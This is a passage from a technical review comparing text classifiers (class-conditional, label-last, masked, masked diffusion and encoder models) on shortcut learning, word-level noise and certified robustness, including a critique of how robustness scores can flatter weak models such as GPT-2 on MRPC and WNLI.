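$$\log p(P \mid H, y) = \log p(y \mid P, H) - \log p(y \mid H) + \log p(P \mid H).$$

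They treat the last term as a constant, which leaves the usual classification objective minus a term for how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. Under this objective, a model gains nothing by relying on the word "nobody" alone.

The researchers approximated the objective in two ways, training on SNLI and testing on 12 other datasets. The milder method improved accuracy on nine of the 12, though by less than 2 points on eight of those, and lowered accuracy on SNLI by up to 2.3 points. The stronger method raised accuracy by as much as 31 points on one dataset and lowered it by as much as 12 on another. Both did worse than the standard classifier on a subset of SNLI chosen to contain fewer shortcuts, where they should have had an advantage. The researchers also tuned the methods on examples from each target dataset, which a developer facing an unknown shift could not do.

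Ding, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Discriminatively-Tuned Generative Classifiers for Robust Natural Language Inference*, predicted the hypothesis from the premise instead. This was more accurate on SNLI than predicting the premise (82.2% against 77.1%). But it puts the shortcut back into the text the model predicts, where the model can learn that "nobody" is more likely after the label "contradiction". Whether class-conditional training discourages a shortcut therefore depends on which part of the input the model predicts. In CivilComments, the group mentions are also part of the predicted text.

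Ding and colleagues also tested how robust their class-conditional model is to scarce training data and wrong labels. With 100 training examples per label, it scored 49.0% on MNLI, compared with 42.7% for the pretrained RoBERTa. With the full dataset, it scored 67.5%, compared with RoBERTa's 87.3%. When they randomly flipped 30% of the training labels in a paraphrase task, their model's accuracy fell from 72.9% to 70.0%. RoBERTa's fell further, from 87.1% to 76.8%, but was still higher. The class-conditional model did score higher with 50% flipped, but in a task with two labels this leaves no information in the training labels, so the result is not evidence of robustness.

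They also ran a small test of the fading gradient. After class-conditional training, they fine-tuned the model to separate the labels, using either cross-entropy or a variant whose gradient for the correct label never shrinks. The variant raised accuracy on ordinary SNLI test data from 80.7% to 82.2%, but they did not test whether it reduced the use of shortcuts.

*Generative and Discriminative Text Classification with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yogatama, Dyer and colleagues, 2017), the first neural comparison, examined small datasets and new labels. LSTMs trained with the classification objective were more accurate than class-conditional LSTMs on all six full datasets, for instance by 92.1% to 90.6% on news topics. With 5 to 1,000 examples per label, the class-conditional LSTMs were usually more accurate on five of the six.

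The difference was much larger when the labels arrived one at a time. After learning four news topics in sequence, the class-conditional model scored 90.2% and the ordinary classifier 40.5%. The classifier failed because of its output gradient. If every current example is about sport, every update raises the score for "sport" and lowers the others, until the classifier predicts only "sport". A class-conditional model can learn what sports articles look like without changing what it has learned about business. This is an advantage under one kind of distribution shift, but it is unrelated to shortcuts. The class-conditional model also took six to eight times as long to train.

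### A contrary result on the same dataset

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on CivilComments in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026. They trained BERT and GPT-2 models of three sizes from scratch and fine-tuned pretrained versions. Each cell gives overall accuracy and then worst-group accuracy:

| Classifier | 3.3 million parameters | 30 million | 120 million | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
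| Encoder with classifier layer | 91.6 / 38.1 | 91.7 / 43.3 | 91.9 / 42.2 | 93.0 / 44.8 |
| Masked model (label in a gap) | 88.6 / 0.0 | 92.3 / 48.3 | 92.1 / 44.2 | 92.5 / 50.0 |
| Label-last | 89.3 / 3.8 | 91.6 / 52.9 | 92.1 / 54.0 | 92.5 / 40.6 |
| Class-conditional | 88.6 / 0.0 | 89.7 / 27.1 | 90.0 / 36.7 | 88.3 / 32.8 |

Here the class-conditional model has the lowest worst-group accuracy in every column, tied with the masked model in the first. The label-last classifier learns to predict the comment's words and then the label, as in the middle row of Li and colleagues' comparison. It scored 54.0 in one study and 35.4 in the other, so the studies' results differ for this classifier as well as for the class-conditional model.

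Model selection could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two studies. Li and colleagues kept the models with the best accuracy averaged equally over the two labels. Kasa and colleagues used a score weighted by how common each label is, which favours models that rarely call a comment toxic. Their class-conditional model was indeed about 10 points more accurate overall and 25 points less accurate in the worst group. They also used one random seed and the same learning rate for every model, a rate typical of fine-tuning, while Li and colleagues searched for good settings. Applying both selection rules to both kinds of model would show whether the studies conflict.

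A second experiment added a shortcut to movie reviews by having a language model rewrite positive ones in Gen Z slang and negative ones in Shakespearean English. When 90% of the training reviews followed this pattern, the class-conditional GPT-2's worst-group accuracy was near zero, compared with about 27% for BERT. One likely reason is that style affects almost every word, while sentiment may depend on two or three. A perfect model would count the style only once, because after "'tis" and "doth", more old-fashioned words are expected under either label. An imperfect model may treat each of them as new evidence that the review is negative and become overconfident.

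Kasa and colleagues also object to the comparison of LDA with logistic regression. LDA has an exact solution and assumes normally distributed data, which gives it an advantage when the data fit that assumption. In Li and colleagues' example, only the shortcut doesn't fit. Kasa and colleagues instead compared two small neural networks, a classifier with 17,410 parameters and a class-conditional model with 18,440, trained by the same procedure on similar artificial data. The class-conditional network did worse both overall and in the worst group, at every amount of data. As the number of noise features grew, its accuracy fell almost to chance, while the classifier's fell only slightly.

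This shows that class-conditional training offers no general protection against shortcuts, but the network may have been a poor example of such training. It predicts each feature with a single normal distribution, which can't fit a shortcut that is usually near one value and sometimes near the opposite one, even with more data. A language model predicts tokens with a softmax, which can represent two likely values, so the failure may not carry over to text.

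Neither study covers damaged text. Kasa and colleagues tested the same types of classifier on random noise in their 2025 study.

### Whether pretraining changes the result

Li and colleagues trained all their main models from scratch so that differences in pretraining data could not affect the comparison. Most developers instead start from a pretrained model, which already represents much of what a sentence means. Fine-tuning might therefore pick up the core features before the gradient fades, and the class-conditional model would then have a smaller advantage.

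The only direct test by Li and colleagues used images. They took a classifier pretrained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, fine-tuned it on CelebA, and compared it with their class-conditional model trained from scratch. Pretraining helped the classifier but closed little of the gap. *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers* (Jaini, Clark and Geirhos, 2024) instead turned pretrained image generators into classifiers and reported near human-level accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image. Li and colleagues caution that the additional training data could explain that result.

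For text, the closest evidence is the last column of the CivilComments table. Compared with training the largest models from scratch, pretraining raised worst-group accuracy for the two models with bidirectional attention (by 2.6 points for the encoder and 5.8 for the masked model) and lowered it for the two with causal attention (by 3.9 points for the class-conditional model and 13.4 for the label-last model). This pattern could be a coincidence, because there was only one seed per model and BERT and GPT-2 were pretrained on different data. Pretraining did not give the class-conditional model a new advantage.

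These pretrained models have fewer than 140 million parameters. Nobody appears to have run the comparison with a current causal model of several billion parameters, although doing so would need no new architecture. A researcher could fine-tune the same pretrained weights once with the label before each comment and once with the label after it, then set the decision threshold so that both versions flag the same number of comments.

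## Five text classifiers under dropped and replaced words

Kasa and colleagues tested classifiers on damaged texts in a 2025 study that won an Outstanding Paper award at the EMNLP conference. They removed words or replaced them with random ones, whereas the experiments on shortcuts left the test texts intact. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine datasets and recorded how much damage each could take before its score fell noticeably. Masked diffusion came first in three of the four main tests, but its lead over an ordinary encoder is mostly too small to be reliable.

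### How the five classifiers learn and answer

The nine datasets cover news topics, film reviews, emotions, hate speech and other kinds of sentiment. Their training sets range from 6,920 to 120,000 texts, and their average text length ranges from 22 to 314 tokens. Three of the datasets use sentences from the same collection of film reviews, so the nine tests are not fully independent.

All the classifiers are Transformers with 1, 6 or 12 layers. The 12-layer versions differ in several ways:

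| Classifier | Attention | Parameters | Training | How it gives a label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | bidirectional | 110 million | 30 passes over the data | classifier layer |
| Masked | bidirectional | 110 million | 200 passes | fills the gap in "The label is □" |
| Class-conditional | causal | 137 million | up to 100 passes | scores the whole text once per label |
| Label-last | causal | 137 million | up to 100 passes | predicts the label after the text |
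| Masked diffusion | bidirectional | 160 million | 200,000 steps of 64 texts | fills the gap in "The label is □" |

The encoder learns only to predict labels, while the other four also learn to predict words. The masked classifier trains at a masking rate of 15%. If the label is as likely to be masked as any other token, the masked classifier predicts each example's label about 30 times in 200 passes, as often as the encoder does in its 30 passes.

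Model size probably does not explain why the diffusion classifier differs from the others, because enlarging the encoder and the masked model to 160 million parameters did not change their performance. The amount of training could still explain the difference, since the diffusion classifier makes about 107 training passes over the largest dataset and 1,850 over the smallest.

The class-conditional classifier doesn't use label frequencies. This is a handicap on the hate-speech dataset, where 78% of the training tweets have one label and 6% have the rarest.

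### Masked diffusion as a training method

In masked diffusion, the training program picks a new masking rate $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 for each text and hides each token with that probability, which gives a damaged text $z$. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) writes the loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{diffusion}} = \mathbb{E}_{\lambda, z}\Big[-\sum_{i:\, z_i = \square} \log p(x_i \mid z)\Big].$$

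The loss counts only the model's predictions at hidden positions. Many versions divide each text's loss by $\lambda$. Since a text of $n$ tokens has $\lambda n$ hidden ones on average, this makes every masking rate count as $n$ predictions on average. The weighted loss is then an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$, so lowering it trains the model to estimate the probability of whole texts. Masked training at a fixed 15% rate does not provide this bound.

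A diffusion model writes text by starting from a row of mask symbols and filling them in over several steps. Using one to classify text is simpler. Kasa and colleagues end each training text with a sentence stating its label, such as "The label is negative", and hide tokens anywhere in the combined text. At test time they hide only the label, and the model fills it in.

Their version learns ratios instead of probabilities. For each word $z$ that could fill a gap, the model outputs a number $s_z$, which estimates how probable the text with $z$ in the gap is compared with the text that still has the mask symbol there. If the correct ratio is $r_z$, each term of the loss depends on $s_z$ through

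$$s_z - r_z \log s_z.$$

The derivative is $1 - r_z/s_z$, so the loss is lowest when $s_z = r_z$.

Training also uses some masking rates more often than others. The rate depends on a noise level $\sigma$ that rises geometrically from 0.0001 to 20, and a token stays visible with probability $e^{-\sigma}$. If training samples this schedule evenly, about 61% of the training texts have less than 15% of their tokens hidden, 20% have between 15% and 85% hidden, and 19% have more than 85% hidden. Weights in the loss compensate for this imbalance.

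### Accuracy and calibration on clean text

Kasa and colleagues trained every classifier on samples of 128 to 4,096 texts and on the full datasets, with three random seeds, for 2,835 runs in total. They measured performance by weighted F1, which is the average of the labels' F1 scores, weighted by how common each label is. A label's F1 score combines precision (of the texts given the label, the share that should have it) with recall (of the texts that should have the label, the share that were given it).

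| Layers | With few training texts | With the full dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | all close to guessing | encoder best |
| 6 | masked diffusion best | encoder ahead of masked diffusion |
| 12 | class-conditional and masked diffusion ahead of the encoder | masked classifier best |

Earlier research on simple linear classifiers found that class-conditional ones learn from fewer examples but end up less accurate. The larger Transformers partly follow this pattern, but the one-layer models do not. On small samples, the label-last classifier generally did worse than the class-conditional one and varied more between runs, but it generally did better on large samples.

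The advantage on small samples may disappear when the models are pretrained. When the group fine-tuned pretrained BERT as an encoder and pretrained GPT-2 as a class-conditional classifier, BERT did better at every sample size on most datasets. However, the two models were pretrained on different data, so the difference in objective may not be the reason.

A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that, for example, labels given a probability of 80% are right about 80% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. On SST-5, which has five labels from "very negative" to "very positive", the 12-layer encoder was well calibrated at every sample size. The masked classifier needed a large sample to match it. With little data, the class-conditional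 classifier was better calibrated than the label-last one on seven of the nine datasets. Larger models were no better calibrated than smaller ones, and sometimes worse.

Kasa and colleagues left masked diffusion out of these calibration tests because their version gave only a yes-or-no answer for each label. Other masked diffusion models do output probabilities.

### How much damage each classifier tolerates

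For the noise tests, the group used the 6- and 12-layer models trained on full datasets. They looked for the lowest share of dropped or replaced tokens at which a classifier lost 10% of its best weighted F1, for example by falling from 0.80 to 0.72. These are the levels in percent, averaged over the nine datasets:

| Classifier | Dropped, 12 layers | Dropped, 6 layers | Replaced, 12 layers | Replaced, 6 layers |
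|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 51.1 | 47.8 | 32.2 | 37.8 |
| Masked | 34.4 | 46.7 | 31.1 | 32.2 |
| Class-conditional | 37.8 | 46.7 | 28.9 | 30.0 |
| Label-last | 46.7 | 51.1 | 22.2 | 21.1 |
| Masked diffusion | 54.4 | 53.3 | 35.6 | 34.4 |

Every classifier tolerated less replacement than dropping. A simple explanation is that dropping "good" removes a clue, while replacing it with "terrible" also adds a false one. Kasa and colleagues attribute the difference to a random token being less probable in its context than the word that would follow a gap. That can't be the whole reason, because a token that is equally improbable under every label doesn't change which label the classifier picks. The encoder also tolerated much less replacement than dropping, even though it doesn't compute word probabilities.

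The order of the classifiers changes with model size. With dropped words, label-last ranks second at 6 layers and third at 12, and the masked classifier falls from 46.7 to 34.4 as the model grows. With replaced words, the encoder ranks first at 6 layers and masked diffusion ranks first at 12.

The order also depends on how large a loss counts. These are the levels of replacement at which the 12-layer classifiers lost different shares of their F1:

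| Classifier | 5% loss | 10% loss | 20% loss | 30% loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 22.2 | 32.2 | 47.8 | 61.1 |
| Masked | 21.1 | 31.1 | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| Class-conditional | 20.0 | 28.9 | 52.2 | 67.8 |
| Label-last | 13.3 | 22.2 | 34.4 | 51.1 |
| Masked diffusion | 16.7 | 35.6 | 52.2 | 73.3 |

Masked diffusion ranks second to last with 5% of the words dropped and first with 30% dropped. The class-conditional classifier goes from slightly behind the encoder to almost 7 points ahead.

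### How small a gap means anything

All the levels in these tables are multiples of 10/9. For example, 51.1 is 46 times 10/9. Including the results for other losses, 100 figures fit this pattern, apart from one rounding slip. The researchers therefore almost certainly raised the noise in steps of 10 percentage points and averaged one value from each of the nine datasets. With steps of 5 points, about half of the averages would have fallen between these multiples.

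The smallest possible gap between two classifiers is 1.1 points, which occurs when one lasts one step longer than the other on one dataset. Averaging separate values for the three seeds would have given multiples of 0.37, so the published levels do not show how much results vary between seeds.

Each value is the first tested level at which the loss reached 10%, so the true level could be up to 10 points lower. If these rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, they give the gap between two classifiers a standard error of 1.4 points, and a gap below about 2.7 points could come from rounding alone. Errors in the F1 scores add to this uncertainty. If each score is off by about one point, a gap needs to be nearly 5 points for dropped words, or 3.5 points for replaced words, to suggest a real difference.

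By this standard, masked diffusion's 3.3-point lead over the encoder at 12 layers is not reliable for either kind of noise. Its average lead over all four tests in the main table is 2.2 points. It is clearer that the 12-layer encoder and diffusion classifier tolerate more dropped words than the class-conditional and masked classifiers, by 13 to 20 points, and that the label-last classifier tolerates the fewest replaced words at both sizes.

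A relative loss also leaves out the starting score. The 12-layer masked classifier was the most accurate on clean text, so it could still have the highest F1 after losing 10%. The same 10% loss is more serious on some datasets than on others. On the hate-speech data, always predicting the most common label would already give a weighted F1 of 0.66.

### Whether training on damaged text gives tolerance

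Kasa and colleagues suggest that masked diffusion tolerates damage because it has learned to recover words from damaged text. Training on some damaged text is not enough, though, because the masked classifier also learned this way but tolerated less damage in all four tests than the encoder, which trained only on intact text.

The diffusion classifier may handle dropped words better than the masked classifier because its training hides more of the text. At a masking rate of 15%, a 25-token text has more than half of its tokens hidden about once in 60,000 training examples. Masked diffusion, with the schedule described above, is expected to hide at least half the tokens in about 28% of examples, so only the diffusion classifier is regularly trained to predict a label from a few remaining words. This does not explain why the encoder did well without such training. The 12-layer masked classifier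 may have learned finer patterns that raise its score on clean text but break easily, though the study did not test this.

The test damage also differs from the training damage. A mask symbol marks where a word is missing, while dropping a word closes the gap and shifts the words after it. Replacement is even less like masking. Every visible word in masked diffusion training is correct, so the model doesn't learn that a visible word might be wrong.

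An experiment with large pretrained models supports this distinction. *DSL-LLaDA* (2026) hides 30% of the tokens in a text, replaces some of the visible ones with random tokens, and measures how often a model fills the gaps correctly. With half of the visible tokens replaced, models trained only with masks were right about 12% of the time, while models also trained with wrong words in the context were right 23% to 30% of the time. Additional training with masks alone did not improve on the original LLaDA, so the gain came from training with wrong words rather than from training longer.

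A model that learns to correct wrong words can also change correct ones. In the same paper, a model called XDLM corrected more random tokens than any other model tested, but left only 45% of the correct tokens unchanged when half the text was damaged. DSL-LLaDA left more than 98% unchanged.

A researcher could test the explanation directly by training three masked classifiers, one at a 15% masking rate, one at 50% and one at a changing rate, with the same number of label predictions for each. Training an encoder on texts with dropped words, without having it predict them, would show whether learning to predict the missing words is necessary.

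### A guarantee from random masking

Training on heavily masked text can protect a classifier even if it never predicts the missing words. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify texts with a fixed share of the words masked. To label a new text, their method makes many copies, masks different random words in each, classifies every copy and takes a majority vote.

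If an attacker changes a few words, most copies hide those words and still get the same label as before. This makes it possible to prove that the vote can't change. Suppose a text has $h$ words, each copy keeps $k$ of them, and the attacker alters $d$ words. The chance that a copy contains at least one altered word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}.$$

If a text has 20 words, 2 of them altered, and each copy keeps 2 words, there are 190 ways to choose the kept words, and 153 of them avoid both altered words. The share that includes an altered word is therefore $\Delta = 37/190$, or 0.195. In the worst case, every copy with an altered word switches to a wrong label. The correct label still wins if it had more than 69.5% of the votes on the original text, because it keeps more than half.

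| Altered words (of 20) | Copies with an altered word | Votes needed for a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| 2 | 19.5% | 69.5% |
| 3 | 28.4% | 78.4% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 86.8% |
| 5 | 44.7% | 94.7% |
| 6 | 52.1% | not possible |

Zeng and colleagues use a less strict condition. An altered word can only take away votes that the correct label had, so they multiply $\Delta$ by $\beta$, the share of correct votes among the copies that include an altered position:

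$$p(x) - p(x') \le \beta\Delta.$$

Here $p(x)$ and $p(x')$ are the correct label's shares of the votes on the original and the altered text. The researchers estimate $\beta$ by the overall share $p(x)$, which lowers the requirement in the example from 69.5% to 62.1%. This estimate is accurate for randomly chosen words, but an attacker would choose the important ones. Copies that include "not good" are more likely to get the right label than the average copy, so $\beta$ is higher than $p(x)$ for the words an attacker would change, and the guarantee is strict only with $\beta = 1$.

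On AG News, a dataset of news topics, the best models could guarantee the labels of at least half the texts against any change to five words, with 90% or more of the words masked. Accuracy on clean text was 91.1% with 90% of the words masked, compared with 96.2% with 40% masked. On SST-2, a dataset of short sentences from film reviews, the best guarantee covered changes to two words. Training on SST-2 failed with 90% of the words masked because too many masked copies lost the words that carry the opinion.

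These guarantees may be one word too high. At a masking rate of 40%, a single altered word remains in 60% of the copies, so even when the vote is unanimous, only 40% of the votes are certain to be unaffected. Zeng and colleagues still report a guarantee of one word at this rate, because their procedure increases the number of altered words until the condition fails and then returns that number instead of the one before it. *MaskPure* (2024), a later defence that estimates its guarantees in a similar way, reports a guarantee of one word at a masking rate of only 10%.

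The method also helped against actual attacks. TextFooler, a program that looks for synonyms to make a classifier answer wrongly, reduced accuracy on AG News to 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa and 55.1% for the voting method at a 90% masking rate. Part of the gain comes from the vote itself, which gives the program less information about whether it is getting closer to a wrong answer. Averaging the copies' scores instead of counting votes gave 42.7% accuracy under attack.

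Five words are about 11% of a typical AG News text, while the classifiers of Kasa and colleagues tolerated random replacement of up to 38% of words with a 10% loss. But random replacement often hits unimportant words, which an attacker would avoid.

### Causal classifiers under noise and under distribution shift

Kasa and colleagues contrast the class-conditional classifier's sensitivity to noise with the finding by Li and colleagues that such classifiers rely less on shortcuts. The two findings are compatible because a shortcut test changes which words go with the label, while a noise test damages the words themselves.

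Having to predict every word can help a classifier learn more than the shortcut, but it can hurt under noise. For a review that is either negative or positive, the class-conditional classifier in effect computes

$$S = \sum_t \log \frac{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, \text{negative})}{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, \text{positive})}$$

and answers "negative" if $S$ is above zero. A random word should add nothing to $S$, since it is equally likely in either kind of review. But a model's estimates for very improbable words are rough. Suppose it gives a random word a probability of one in a million under one label and three in a million under the other. $S$ then changes by 1.1, as much as for a real opinion word that is three times as common under one label. Four such words, with random signs, typically shift $S$ by about 2.2. These numbers are only an illustration. An encoder has to predict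 only the label, so it can learn to give most words little weight.

This account does not fit all the results. It predicts the largest disadvantage for replaced words, but at 12 layers the class-conditional classifier is 13 points behind the encoder with dropped words and only 3 points behind with replaced ones. At 6 layers the two are almost equal with dropped words. If the allowed loss is 20% instead of 10%, the 6-layer class-conditional classifier tolerates a higher rate of dropped words than the encoder, 81.1% compared with 71.1%. The advantage under distribution shift is also unsettled, because Kasa and colleagues found the reverse on toxic comments in their 2026 follow-up.

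The comparison between the two causal classifiers is cleaner because they share an architecture and differ mainly in where the label goes. At both sizes, label-last tolerated more dropping than class-conditional (by 8.9 points at 12 layers and 4.4 at 6) but less replacement (by 6.7 and 8.9 points). Kasa and colleagues suggest that wrong words in the context directly disturb the prediction of a label that comes last, while a class-conditional classifier starts from a correct label and adds up evidence from the whole text. So causal attention alone doesn't determine how sensitive a classifier is to noise.

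### Comparisons with pretrained models

Nobody appears to have repeated this noise test with pretrained versions of all five classifiers. The closest comparison is by Yadav, Patro and Agneeswaran (2026), in *Beyond the Bidirectional Promise*, who tested two pairs of large models, each with one masked diffusion model and one causal model. They damaged prompts in 32 ways, including typos, dropped words and synonyms, and measured the share of its clean accuracy that each model lost. The average losses in percent were:

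| Task | LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | Llama 3 8B (causal) | Dream 7B (diffusion) | Qwen2.5 7B (causal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 31.9 | 40.8 | 34.5 | 33.3 |
| School mathematics | 30.6 | 47.0 | 37.4 | 31.5 |
| Science questions | 25.2 | 35.4 | 20.4 | 20.0 |

LLaDA lost less than Llama 3 on all three tasks, but Dream had no advantage over Qwen2.5, the model it started from. Comparing Dream with Qwen2.5 is the better test of what diffusion training adds, because LLaDA and Llama 3 also had different training data. Diffusion training did improve Dream's recall of facts in reverse, so its lack of effect here is not because it changed the model too little.

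A model can lose a smaller share of its accuracy than another and still answer fewer questions correctly. On damaged trivia questions, LLaDA was right 12.8% of the time and Llama 3 was right 32.3% of the time.

Dream's result in mathematics is doubtful. Its clean accuracy in the noise test was 19.0%, compared with 82.5% for Qwen2.5. In the calibration test, its average confidence was 98.3% and its calibration error was 18.3 points. A calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, which would be 79 points at 19.0% accuracy. The calibration results fit an accuracy of about 80%, so the two sets of figures probably come from different runs or settings.

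Yadav and colleagues point out that a diffusion model fills in only its answer and leaves the prompt as it is, so it doesn't repair damaged words in the prompt. They tried five ways of masking parts of the prompt and letting the model fill them in before it answered. None improved the results, even though simple classifiers could use the models' internal vectors to tell damaged tokens from intact ones with over 93% accuracy. Detecting a damaged word is evidently easier than recovering the right one or answering correctly despite it.

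The diffusion models were also overconfident, with a higher calibration error than their causal counterparts in five of six comparisons on clean text. With 30% noise, their confidence stayed at 93% or higher while their accuracy fell sharply. Part of this overconfidence may come from how confidence was measured. The probabilities were taken from a pass over the model's finished answer, where all the tokens are visible, and masked diffusion training does not adjust the outputs at visible positions.

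Other results suggest that later training can matter more than the pretraining objective. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared eight encoders that had been pretrained in six different ways. Noise affected the encoders to different degrees at first, but they all declined along nearly the same curve after a short round of contrastive training, which moves the vectors of related texts closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart.

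Tao and colleagues also found that models with very different architectures responded similarly to damaged words but differently to damaged characters. They attribute this to typos changing a word's tokens, which disturbs the input more than dropping the word. The tests by Kasa and colleagues drop or replace whole tokens, so their results may not apply to typos. In *Beyond Clean Text*, where the noise included spelling errors, the encoder XLM-R large lost an average of 11.4 F1 points, considerably more than the generative models.

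## BERT, GPT-2 and T5 under eight kinds of edit

*On Robustness of Finetuned Transformer-based NLP Models* (Neerudu, Oota and colleagues, 2023) tested three pretrained models, BERT-base, GPT-2 and T5-base, on text with eight kinds of edit. T5 combines an encoder, which processes the input, with a decoder, which produces the answer as text. The study concluded that GPT-2 was the most robust, followed by T5 and then BERT. All three models are now old, but the study is still worth examining because its robustness score can make a weak model look robust.

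### Which layers fine-tuning changed

The group used nine tasks from GLUE. They downloaded BERT models that had already been fine-tuned, but fine-tuned GPT-2 and T5 themselves. To find out which layers fine-tuning had changed, they ran 100 sentences through each model before and after fine-tuning. At each layer they averaged the token vectors into one vector of 768 numbers per sentence. They compared the two sets of vectors using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether the same pairs of sentences are similar in both versions of the model.

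Let $X$ and $Y$ contain the sentence vectors before and after fine-tuning, with one row per sentence. The matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$ then contain a similarity for every pair of sentences. After centring both matrices, which removes the effect of the average vector and gives $K'$ and $L'$, CKA is the cosine similarity between them:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{ij} K'_{ij} L'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K'^2_{ij}}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L'^2_{ij}}}.$$

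Suppose a model represents each review by a single number. Before fine-tuning, the number is 1 for reviews about soup and 0 for reviews about films. After fine-tuning on sentiment, it is 1 for positive reviews and 0 for negative ones. A positive soup review, a negative soup review and a positive film review have the values (1, 1, 0) before fine-tuning and (1, 0, 1) after, and the CKA between the two sets of values is 0.25. If fine-tuning had only doubled every number, CKA would be 1.

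On most tasks, CKA fell gradually over the early layers and more steeply over the later ones. Fine-tuning changed fewer layers in GPT-2 than in BERT, but it changed GPT-2's last layers more. T5 showed a pattern like BERT's, with larger changes. BERT and GPT-2 changed least on RTE and WNLI, the two tasks with the fewest training examples.

Neerudu and colleagues take GPT-2's mostly higher CKA values as a sign that its pretrained vectors are more generally useful. But GPT-2 scored below BERT on all nine tasks, so it may have changed less because it learned less. CKA also tends to be high when there are few sentences and many dimensions. With 100 sentences and 768 dimensions, two sets of unrelated random vectors would score about 0.88. The vectors of real models vary in fewer directions, which reduces this problem, but small differences in CKA are still hard to interpret.

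The group also trained a small classifier on each layer and recorded which layers' classifiers lost the most accuracy when the text was edited. In BERT, these were mainly the classifiers on the first and last layers. The results of Voita and colleagues suggested that a wrong word would disturb the lowest layers of a masked model most, which matches the drop in the first layers but not in the last. However, a classifier's accuracy can fall sharply even if the vectors move only slightly.

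### Eight edits and one score

The edits were:

- dropping nouns
- dropping verbs
- dropping the first word
- dropping the last word
- swapping words
- adding irrelevant words, equal to 10% of the text
- changing characters, each with a probability of 10%
- switching the gender of words, such as "him" to "her"

The robustness score is performance on edited text divided by performance on clean text. A score of 1 means the edit did not change performance, and a score above 1 means performance improved.

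The edits differ in severity. Changing a tenth of the characters damages about 41% of five-letter words, whereas another edit only drops the first word. Switching gender leaves texts without gendered words unchanged, so the high scores for this edit don't show that the models are free of gender bias.

The table lists clean performance and the average score over the eight edits for BERT, GPT-2 and T5, in that order. Clean performance is accuracy, except on CoLA and STS-B, where it is a correlation with the correct answers.

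| Task | Clean performance | Average robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 0.564 / 0.417 / 0.489 | 0.39 / 0.48 / 0.41 |
| MRPC (do two news sentences mean the same?) | 0.831 / 0.721 / 0.859 | 0.91 / 0.99 / 0.94 |
| RTE (does one sentence imply another?) | 0.641 / 0.567 / 0.656 | 0.94 / 1.00 / 0.95 |
| SST-2 (film-review sentiment) | 0.935 / 0.913 / 0.936 | 0.96 / 0.96 / 0.96 |
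| STS-B (how similar are two sentences?) | 0.849 / 0.702 / 0.864 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.84 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 0.888 / 0.877 / 0.887 | 0.96 / 0.97 / 0.96 |
| MNLI (implication, three labels) | 0.841 / 0.818 / 0.858 | 0.89 / 0.89 / 0.89 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 0.908 / 0.871 / 0.917 | 0.93 / 0.94 / 0.93 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 0.651 / 0.637 / 0.616 | 1.00 / 1.01 / 1.02 |

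Almost all of GPT-2's lead comes from CoLA, MRPC and RTE. On SST-2, STS-B, QQP, MNLI and QNLI, each of the three models averages 0.92.

### How a weak model gets a high score

The largest difference on MRPC is for changed characters, where BERT scores 0.43 and GPT-2 0.97. Multiplying these scores by each model's accuracy on clean text gives an accuracy on edited text of 36% for BERT and 70% for GPT-2. But in *GLUE*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) report that 68% of MRPC pairs are labelled "equivalent". A classifier that always gave this answer would therefore have 68% accuracy, only 4 points below GPT-2 on clean text.

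Suppose changed characters made all three models useless, so that they always gave the most common answer. GPT-2 would still get a robustness score of 0.94, because it had little accuracy to lose. The last column gives this score for each model, using 50% as the share of the most common answer on RTE, where the labels are balanced:

| Task and model | Clean accuracy | Score, changed characters | Edited accuracy | Score if it always gave the most common answer |
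|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC, BERT | 0.831 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| MRPC, GPT-2 | 0.721 | 0.97 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MRPC, T5 | 0.859 | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| RTE, BERT | 0.641 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| RTE, GPT-2 | 0.567 | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| RTE, T5 | 0.656 | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.76 |

On MRPC, GPT-2 lost about half of its small advantage over the constant answer, though its score shows a loss of only 3%. BERT's 36% is close to the 32% it would get by always answering "not equivalent". Typos in different places make two sentences look less alike, so BERT may have labelled nearly every damaged pair "not equivalent". This is a real failure, and GPT-2 answered far more of the damaged pairs correctly. But the same behaviour would have given BERT a high score if most MRPC pairs had been "not equivalent".

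On RTE, GPT-2 kept most of its advantage over guessing when characters were changed, but that advantage was less than 7 points on the unedited text. Its accuracy rose slightly when the nouns were removed, with a score of 1.01. Without nouns, it is often impossible to tell whether one sentence implies another, so GPT-2 was probably making little use of them when they were present.

WNLI is the clearest case of a high robustness score that may not reflect robustness. BERT's clean accuracy is 65.1%, the same as *SqueezeBERT* (2020) reports for always predicting the most common answer. BERT also scores 1.00 for all eight edits, as would a classifier that ignores its input. *SuperGLUE* (2019) reports the same problem on WinoGender, where models with near-random accuracy treated male and female pronouns almost equally.

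Comparing the models by performance on edited text gives a different ranking. GPT-2 alone has the highest robustness score in 30 of the 64 combinations of task and edit, leaving out WNLI, but it performs best on edited text in only about six, and a few others are too close to call. When extra words were added to MRPC pairs, for example, GPT-2 had a robustness score of 1.00 and BERT 0.93, but BERT was right on 77% of the edited pairs and GPT-2 on 72%.

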